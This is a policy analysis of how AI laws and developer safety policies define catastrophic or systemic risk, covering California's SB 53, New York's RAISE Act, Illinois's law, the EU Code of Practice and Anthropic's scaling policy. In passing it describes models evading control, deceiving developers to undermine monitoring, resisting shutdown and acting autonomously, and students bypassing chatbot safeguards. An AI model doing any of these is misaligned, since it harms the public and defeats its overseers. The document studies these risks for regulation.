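# Catastrophic risk in AI law and in developers' safety policies: harm definitions and actor thresholds

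## Two ways of defining which AI risks count as catastrophic

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the safety policies of the companies that build them both treat a small class of risks as catastrophic and attach special duties to it, but they define that class differently. The laws mostly use the size of the possible harm, measured in casualties and dollars, while the companies' policies mostly use whom a model would help to do harm and how much it would help them.

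California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model provides expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

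Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a good example of a developer's policy, sets out how the company manages the gravest risks from its Claude models. One of its thresholds is the point at which a model could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The policy gives an undergraduate degree in a technical subject as an example of such a background. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, but the threshold contains no figure for that damage. This version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

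SB 53 uses a harm definition, which identifies risks by the kind and size of the harm. Anthropic uses an actor threshold, a level of capability that it describes by the sort of person or group a model would help and how much the model would help them.

### Models, frameworks, thresholds and uplift

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53 defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", the companies that train these models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

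Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. One such protection is tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer tests the model and adds the protections if the model has reached the threshold.

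Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to do harm that comes from using the model, compared with the tools the actor would otherwise have. Its size therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison. OpenAI, in the framework that METR surveyed, compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic (2023), in its first policy, compared the risk from a model with the risk that already came from sources such as search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". The worry was presumably that if the baseline included recent chatbots, each new model would add only a little to what people could already do, and the industry as a whole could become very dangerous without any one model crossing a threshold. Similarly, SB 53's definition excludes a risk from information that a model outputs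 if the same information is publicly accessible, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models).

### The chain from actor to harm

In both definitions, an actor uses a model's capability to carry out an act that causes harm. The actor may be a person, a group, or the model itself when nobody is directing it. The capability is something the model can do that is useful for causing harm. The act could be releasing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid's control system.

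| Link | SB 53 (weapons part) | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone | People with basic technical training |
| Capability | "Expert-level assistance" | Significant help |
| Act | Creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and using it |
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |

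The harm definition specifies the harm precisely but applies whoever the actor is, so fifty-one casualties are enough whether the model helped a lone student or a foreign weapons programme. The actor threshold specifies the actor and the capability, but readers have to judge for themselves how large the toll must be. Both describe the act in broad terms.

SB 53 and Anthropic's policy can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model is useless to amateurs but saves a team of trained microbiologists months of work on a known pathogen. On a literal reading, the model falls below Anthropic's threshold for people with basic training. It also falls below the policy's separate threshold for new weapons, because the pathogen is already known. It could still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the statute sets no condition on who receives the help.

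Developers still take harm into account when they write their thresholds, even where the finished threshold contains no figure for it. Google DeepMind's framework, which METR quotes, works backward from harm to capabilities. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

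The two types of definition overlap. The phrase "expert-level assistance" describes a capability but appears in a harm definition, and Anthropic's 2023 policy used figures to define catastrophic risk. It set the scale at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the dollar figure is more than a hundred times California's threshold. The 2026 policy defines the term without numbers. In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. An incident that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold for deaths but fall far short of the harms described in that footnote, so "catastrophic risk" covers quite different events in California's law and Anthropic's current policy.

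Actor thresholds also don't work when the model itself is the actor, because there is no person whose abilities it raises and so no uplift to measure. A harm definition still applies, since the number of casualties doesn't depend on who caused them. Developers have had to write a different kind of threshold for this case. Anthropic's is still based on capability but specifies no human actor. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects on the odds of a global catastrophe.

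### From voluntary policies to state laws

The companies' policies came first and were voluntary. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19 of that year. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at an international AI summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed binding duties on AI developers, already defined the risks it covered by their harm. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" that their models did not cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage to physical or digital infrastructure, according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to selecting models by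 the cost and computing power of their training. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law confined to the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. Nowhere in the message did he object to the harm figures, and he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The European Union's AI Act uses its own term, systemic risk, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission received the final text of a Code of Practice. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power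 to enforce them for new models in August 2026, and will gain it for models that were already on the market in August 2027.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists a compulsory shutdown switch, duties that began before training, and annual outside audits among the provisions cut from the earlier bill. SB 53 kept a harm definition but raised its dollar threshold from $500 million to $1 billion. It also kept a threshold based on computing power, which is a little surprising given the veto message's criticism of such thresholds.

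SB 53 mainly added legal force to the voluntary system. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into public accountability, and notes that much of the law codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. The legislature similarly stated in the bill's opening findings that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

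New York and Illinois then adopted California's definition. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on March 27, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the same definition of catastrophic risk in both states' laws. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as virtually identical to the other two. The Illinois law also requires a yearly audit by an independent outside party, a requirement that California had dropped and that no other state has, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and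 colleagues, 2026). It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits don't begin until a year later. In December 2026, California's law was the only one of the three in force.

### The decision before release

Many of SB 53's duties apply before any harm occurs. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from a new frontier model, and of their results, before or when it releases the model. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

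A company can easily tell whether the law covers it by counting the operations used in training and checking last year's revenue. It is much harder to tell whether a particular model poses a catastrophic risk, because the definition concerns more than 50 casualties and none have occurred when the model is released. At that point, the company has only test results. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, helped novices. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tasks. These results are evidence about actors and capabilities, and using them to estimate the number of people harmed requires further assumptions.

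The legislature left those assumptions to the companies. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it prescribes none. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents this as a deliberate bargain in which the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design the risk management and disclose their evidence, and public bodies get the means to check it. A developer might reuse the thresholds from its voluntary policy. Anthropic, at least formally, addresses SB 53's definition in compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy.

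Under either arrangement, someone at the company has to decide whether giving a certain amount of help to a certain kind of person creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties. This decision may come well before release, because SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state summaries of those assessments, by default every three months.

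## The harm definition in California, New York and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets two conditions. There must be a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, and that harm must come about in one of three ways: the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a crime unsupervised, or escapes its developer's control. Summaries of the law often present the two harm thresholds and the three ways as five alternatives. Under that reading, any loss of control would be a catastrophic risk, even a harmless one.

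Leaving out the three ways the harm must come about is just as misleading. The synopsis in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, equates catastrophic risks with those "that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A reader who stopped there would think the bill covered any sufficiently deadly use of a model.

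The definition is ambiguous partly because of the statute's grammar. The sentence lists casualties, then dollar damage, then the words "arising from a single incident", which could apply to the damage alone. On that reading, a foreseeable risk of 51 deaths would count regardless of what the model had done. The committee's fuller account of the definition applies the phrase to both kinds of harm, stating that "such harm" must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. Committee analyses aren't law, but California courts consult them when a statute is ambiguous.

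### The wording, piece by piece

The definition is in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. In May 2026, the text of that section on Counsel Stack, a legal database, matched AGORA's copy of the enacted bill word for word.

The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", but the act doesn't define either adjective or set a minimum probability. In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it, and material if it is big enough to affect a decision. A developer that put the chance of a 51-casualty incident at one in a hundred would presumably have to call the risk material. The wording gives very little guidance on a one-in-a-million chance of an incident that could cause tens of thousands of casualties.

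The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This wording covers internal use and the storage of model weights that might be stolen.

That activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. The act thus applies materiality twice, to the size of the risk and to the model's share in causing the harm. "Contribute" is a fairly low causal standard. The model doesn't have to be the main cause, and on a plain reading it can contribute even if the harm would have happened without it.

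The casualty figure covers people killed or seriously injured. The most natural reading is that the two are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The act doesn't define "serious injury". The dollar figure covers damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, which probably includes money held in an account. A separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity. Without this exclusion, a fall in share price could make a modest incident at a large listed company legally catastrophic. If an attack destroyed $300 million of a company's equipment and took $5 billion off its market value, only the $300 million would count.

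The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

- **Weapons:** it gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- **Autonomy:** with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
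- **Control:** it evades the control of its developer or its user.

The autonomy and control pathways overlap, but each covers cases the other does not. If a thief tells an agent to rob a bank and leaves it to act on its own, the case falls under autonomy alone because the agent is obeying its user. A model that escapes its user's control and accidentally shuts down a hospital network falls under control, even though it may not have committed a crime.

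The definition also has three exclusions. One covers publicly accessible information, but only when a model outputs it, so it matters mostly for weapons. A developer couldn't use it to excuse a cyberattack that a model carried out by following a public manual. The information must be publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form", and it is unclear whether that includes an answer whose facts are all in print but scattered over forty papers. The committee contrasts a search engine, which might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can synthesize that information and guide the user through making a pathogen. This suggests that the exclusion doesn't cover an answer that assembles and explains scattered facts, though a developer could argue otherwise.

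Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion seems redundant because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### Capability language inside a harm definition

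The weapons pathway describes a capability, and it could go into a developer's safety framework almost unchanged.

The bill's history explains this. In its July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version with a separate term, "dangerous capability", for a model's capacity to do any of four things, the first of which was to provide expert-level assistance with CBRN weapons. That version defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale harm "involving a dangerous capability". Later amendments merged the two definitions. In its September analysis, the committee still called each of the three pathways "a capability" that would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed.

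The merger did change the wording in one respect. The July text depended on what a model had the capacity to do, while the final text depends on an incident in which a model is "doing" it. This probably changes little for a developer assessing a model before release, since the main way to foresee that a model will do something is to find out whether it can.

"Expert-level assistance" could mean help as good as an expert consultant's advice, or help that enables someone without training to perform like an expert. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted after the governor signed the bill, paraphrases the pathway as "CBRN uplift", which fits the second meaning better.

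The readings give different results for three users. An experienced virologist who gets excellent advice from a model receives expert-quality help, but the model doesn't raise the virologist to expert level, because the virologist was already there. A novice who gets the same advice but can't follow it also receives expert-quality help but becomes no more capable. Another novice ends up with a working weapon after the model patiently coaches them through elementary matters, such as which supplies to order, how to keep a culture clean and what a failed batch looks like. No single answer would impress a specialist, so this coaching is expert-level assistance only if the phrase refers to the level the user reaches.

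The model in the earlier example, which helped only trained microbiologists, therefore poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only on the quality reading. The grammar favors that reading, since "expert-level" modifies "assistance", but the committee's discussion of the danger supports the other one. The committee worries about "untrained malicious actors" and cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students spent an hour with chatbots, bypassed the chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens.

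The choice of reading also affects testing. A developer can measure the quality of a model's help by having specialists grade its answers, but to measure the change in what a user can do, it has to give the model to novices and see how far they get. No court has to choose between the readings before a model is released, so a cautious developer would run both tests.

### Four invented cases

If a group used a model's expert-level advice to make a nerve agent and released it in two cities a week apart, killing 40 people each time, it is unclear whether the act would count the 80 deaths together. It counts harm from "a single incident" but doesn't define the term. The July version would have counted them together, because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and a planned pair of attacks is surely a scheme. Lawmakers removed "scheme, or course of conduct",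 which gives a developer a good argument that they meant linked attacks to count separately.

The argument would matter less than it seems, because a nerve agent that killed 40 people would very likely seriously injure at least 11 others, so each attack would pass the threshold by itself. The definition also concerns risk, and the actual toll is only evidence of that risk. If a model's help led to 40 deaths, a larger crowd or a change in the wind could have raised the toll to 60, and it would be hard to argue afterward that more than 50 casualties had been unforeseeable.

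If an AI agent working without supervision stole $900 million from a bank, the theft would clearly satisfy the autonomy pathway but fall $100 million short of the $1 billion threshold. A fall in the bank's share price couldn't make up the difference, though damage to its computer systems might. The same theft would have been well over the $500 million threshold in SB 1047.

The largest gap in the definition is for cyberattacks directed by humans. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in a power company's software and write the attack code. Gang members choose the targets, check the code and launch it, causing $2 billion in damage. That is twice the act's threshold, but none of the pathways applies. The attack involves no CBRN weapon, and the gang provides meaningful human oversight, which counts even if it is malicious. The model is also doing what its user wants, so it hasn't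 evaded the user's control. A prosecutor might reply that the gang had tricked the model past its safeguards, and that the model had therefore evaded its *developer's* control. This seems strained, because the gang did the evading.

Earlier texts would have covered the attack. The July version included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human involvement. The final text of SB 1047 covered models that gave precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure. The omission is odd because the legislature's findings in SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking as one of the dangers that prompted the law.

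The word "meaningful" will also be hard to apply when supervision is partial. A gang that approves every command exercises meaningful oversight, while one that types a single instruction in the evening and finds the company's data wiped in the morning probably does not. Many real operations would fall between the two, with a person glancing at the agent's progress every few hours. For crimes other than cyberattacks, the July text required only "limited human intervention", so the final wording excludes some partly supervised conduct that the earlier wording included.

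A final example is a cell of chemists who work for a year on an attack that kills 60 people. A model helps with one of the plan's twenty steps, keeping the agent stable during storage. If the chemists would have been stuck there without it, the model's contribution was material and its help presumably expert-level. If the model had instead only translated a supplier's invoice, its help would have been neither. SB 53 contains no test for deciding the case in between, where the model saved the chemists two weeks on a problem they would have solved anyway.

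An early version of SB 1047 did include an uplift test in its harm definition. According to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered a model's capability to enable listed harms only if they would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model. This test would probably have excluded the two-week saving but included help with the step on which the chemists were stuck.

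### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 uses a second term, critical safety incident, for events that a frontier developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act lists four kinds:

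- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes a death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

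These have very different minimums. One injured person is enough when the cause is stolen weights or a loss of control. Deception by a model requires no injury if it shows that the risk has grown. The 50-casualty figure applies only through the references to catastrophic risk, and its effect there is unclear. A chatbot's advice could contribute to a chemical attack with 40 casualties without any theft of weights, loss of control or deception by the model. The developer would then have to report the attack only if a catastrophic risk can "materialize" without reaching the figure that defines it. If it cannot, the developer would not have to report the attack, even though it would have to report a broken wrist caused by a runaway model.

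The requirement of actual injury was added late in the drafting of California's bill. In the July version, any unauthorized access to a model's weights was a critical safety incident, with or without consequences. The definition also covered any deception aimed at undermining the developer's controls outside a test, whether or not it demonstrated increased risk, and any loss of control that damaged property. The September analysis describes the change as limiting certain categories "to those that actually result in harm". The change makes the state's information less timely, because a thief can run or modify stolen weights for months before anyone is hurt, and until then this definition doesn't require the developer to tell California about the theft.

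The act's whistleblower chapter defines the same term more broadly, in section 1107 of the Labor Code. There, theft of or tampering with model weights counts if it leads to property damage or loss, not only death or injury. The chapter also refers throughout to foundation models instead of frontier models, so it covers general-purpose models below the 10^26 training threshold if a frontier developer built them.

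In this chapter, the wider version only determines which employees are covered, namely those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It doesn't enlarge the duty to report incidents to the state. The chapter's separate definition of catastrophic risk has more effect, because it determines what those employees may safely disclose. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules. The protection could therefore cover a warning about a smaller model that the company has no duty to assess under the main part of the law. The harm figures are the same in both places, so the danger still has to be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. In a joint letter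 that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the standard was "inherently subjective".

### How the figures reached 50 and $1 billion

SB 1047 originally set a dollar threshold for damage but no minimum number of deaths. The analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee lists CBRN weapons that cause "mass casualties", and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from autonomous AI conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. It was therefore unclear whether 30 deaths, for example, would count as mass casualties. The bill still had the same two measures when the Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 in August 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

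SB 53 replaced the phrase with a casualty count. By July 2025, the bill specified more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. By the amendments of September 5, the casualty threshold had dropped from more than 100 people to more than 50, and the dollar figure was unchanged.

The September analysis gives no reason for either number. It presents the late amendments as a series of concessions to the bill's opponents: lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits, added the exclusions for public information and lost equity, and cut the maximum penalty. The lower casualty threshold is harder to explain because halving it made the law cover more, and the analysis doesn't list this change. Supporters may have won the lower number in return for the narrower wording elsewhere, but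 this is a guess.

The analysis does give a reason for the general shape of the definition. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This advice explains the pathways and the exclusion of public information, but it doesn't help decide whether the threshold should be 50 casualties or 100.

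The reduction from 100 to 50 probably matters less than the narrowing of the pathways. Estimates of a hypothetical attack's toll are uncertain by far more than a factor of two, so few assessments would come out differently at 50 than at 100. Removing assistance with cyberattacks excluded a whole class of harm from the definition, however large the damage.

Section 22757.14 of SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend updates. These definitions determine who is regulated. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. According to the committee, the department may propose criteria based on a model's capabilities in place of computing power or revenue. The review doesn't cover the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The act also doesn't adjust the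 dollar figure for inflation, so it will slowly become easier to reach.

### New York's two versions and the Illinois law

New York's legislature started from a different definition, "critical harm", in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The term meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". The harm had to come through a CBRN weapon or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

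The bill's casualty figure was twice California's final one, but much of the remaining wording was broader. The bill didn't require a single incident, so three linked attacks that killed 40 people each would together have met the figure, whereas under SB 53 each might fall short. It covered any weapon that a model had materially enabled, whether or not the help was expert-level. It also included every crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so it would have covered a model that burned down $2 billion of warehouses on its own. California's list of crimes doesn't include arson, so under SB 53 the fire would count only if the model had started it through a cyberattack or had evaded someone's control. Like SB 53, the bill did not cover the $2 billion cyberattack under human direction.

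New York's bill also had a rule for harm that a human inflicts with a model's help, which SB 53 addresses only with the words "materially contribute". The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols. In the case of the cell of chemists, the rule's application would have depended on how much the one step mattered, how predictable their misuse was, and what the developer could have done to prevent or reduce the harm.

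The definition also mattered more in the June text, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its list of reportable "safety incidents" included the theft of model weights and the critical failure of a safety control, even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

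Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the accompanying memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. Her compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replaced much of the original text with California's language.

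The amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original harm definition with one whose figures, pathways and exclusions all match those in California's SB 53. It also dropped the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, and reduced the three-part rule on human intermediaries to a sentence that allows a developer to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definition.

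| Text | Casualties | Damage | How harm adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Could include a series of cyberattacks |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No limit to one incident |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |
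| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | One incident |

Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, a model that poses a catastrophic risk under one of the three states' laws should also pose one under the other two. But one state's courts don't have to follow another's interpretation, so courts in California and New York could still interpret "expert-level assistance" differently.

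The three laws also list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but they set different reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses one definition of an incident throughout, including in its whistleblower section, so it has no equivalent of California's wider definition. The amended New York act has no whistleblower section.

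New York's and Illinois's laws also provide more opportunity than California's to revisit the harm thresholds. Each requires a yearly report that may recommend changes to any part of the law, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. New York's reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 1, 2029.

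## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build products on a model and pass them on to users. The Act does not set a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for these risks.

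The Act doesn't define "significant", but it defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can count. It comes closest to giving a scale in *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which lists a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity. The same list includes the spread of false or discriminatory content, so the chain reaction can't be a minimum scale of harm.

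The harm also doesn't have to come from a single incident. If a popular chatbot slightly damaged the mental health of millions of people over several years, no single event would come near California's threshold of 50 casualties, but the combined harm could have a significant effect on public health. To count as a systemic risk, the damage would still have to come from capabilities at the frontier.

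That condition makes the definition relative, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and these change as the technology improves. Suppose one model could help a novice make a nerve agent, and two years later every cheap model could do the same. On a literal reading, the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models and would stop being systemic, although just as many people could die. The Code of Practice largely avoids this odd result by requiring its signatories to assess four named risks for every model the rules cover.

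### How a model comes under the rules

A company can come under the rules before anyone has shown that its model poses a systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The article contains no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission's question-and-answer page lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria, so wide use can help bring a model under the rules.

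*Article 52* gives a company two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model passes the threshold, or once the company learns that it will. The company can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the company hears of the decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the Commission's guidance. Under California's law, a developer can't escape its duties by showing that its model is harmless.

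The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would cover too many models. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they wrote that they had drafted the text for about 5 to 15 providers, but that by some estimates hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider updating the figure, adding thresholds based on capability, and making the presumption easier to contest. As of July 27, 2026, the figure in the Act was still 10^25.

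### The four specified risks

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four systemic risks that every signatory to the Safety and Security chapter must assess. The wording refers to both actors and impact.

| Specified risk | Wording about actors | Wording about impact |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN attacks or accidents | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | "Significantly increasing the potential impact achieved" |
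| Loss of control | None, apart from the humans who can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | None |
| Cyber offence | Same as for CBRN | Same as for CBRN; the attacks must be "large-scale" and "sophisticated" |
| Harmful manipulation | None about who does the manipulating | Targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" |

The phrase about barriers to entry, which echoes Recital 110, is an uplift test that doesn't specify the actor's skill. The Code refers only to "malicious actors", whereas Anthropic's threshold specifies people with basic technical backgrounds. The phrase fits novices best, because an expert has already overcome most of the barriers. The wording about impact covers experts who could have built a weapon anyway but build a deadlier one with the model's help.

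Neither phrase clearly covers the earlier example, in which a model saves trained microbiologists months of work on a known pathogen. The microbiologists could already do the work, and the pathogen is no deadlier than before. The Code probably still covers this case, because both phrases follow the words "this includes", and the Code's glossary treats such lists as a minimum. The broader risk is that of "enabling" a CBRN attack or accident.

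The Code also covers a case that SB 53's definition omits, in which a criminal gang directs a model in a $2 billion attack on a power company. Its cyber offence category applies even when humans oversee the model, and it gives finding vulnerabilities and writing attack code as examples of how a model might help.

Loss of control, as the Code of Practice describes it, does not require harm. A model that resisted every attempt to shut it down but injured nobody would be an example, while SB 53 would also require a risk of harm above its thresholds. SB 53 has no counterpart to the Code's risk of harmful manipulation. A covert persuasion campaign that swung an election could undermine democratic processes without killing anyone or damaging property.

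Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and threats to privacy and "non-human welfare". The company decides whether each risk is systemic by considering features such as how quickly the harm could happen, whether it could set off other harms, and how hard it would be to reverse. This gives the company much more discretion than it has over the four specified risks.

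### From a scenario to a decision

The Code requires a signatory to complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and to state some steps in terms of capability and others in terms of harm.

| Step | What the company produces | Terms it must use |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | A list that includes the four specified risks | Types of harm, with the capabilities and other factors that could cause them |
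| Write scenarios | Accounts of how each risk might materialize | No fixed terms |
| Model the risk | Pathways from the model to the harm | No fixed terms |
| Estimate the risk | An estimate for each risk | Probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words |
| Set tiers | Measurable levels of risk | Capabilities; the company may add risk estimates and other measures |
| Decide on acceptance | A judgment on each risk and on the overall risk | The tiers or other criteria, with a safety margin |
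| Proceed or stop | A decision on development, release or use | Whether the risks are acceptable |

A company about to release a model with strong knowledge of biology would already have CBRN on its list of risks, so it could go straight to writing systemic risk scenarios. The Code doesn't fix their number or length. In one scenario, a small group with some laboratory training might try to make and release a known pathogen with guidance from the model. In another, experts might use the model to make a pathogen more dangerous. The Code doesn't require a scenario to specify an actor or a death toll, though it would be hard to write a useful one without any idea of who is using the model.

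To model the first scenario, the company would divide the plot into stages, from planning to release, and work out where the group would probably fail without help and whether it could get past the model's safeguards. The evidence could come from published research, expert interviews, past incidents and tests of the model. The Code lists human uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model, as one possible test but doesn't require them.

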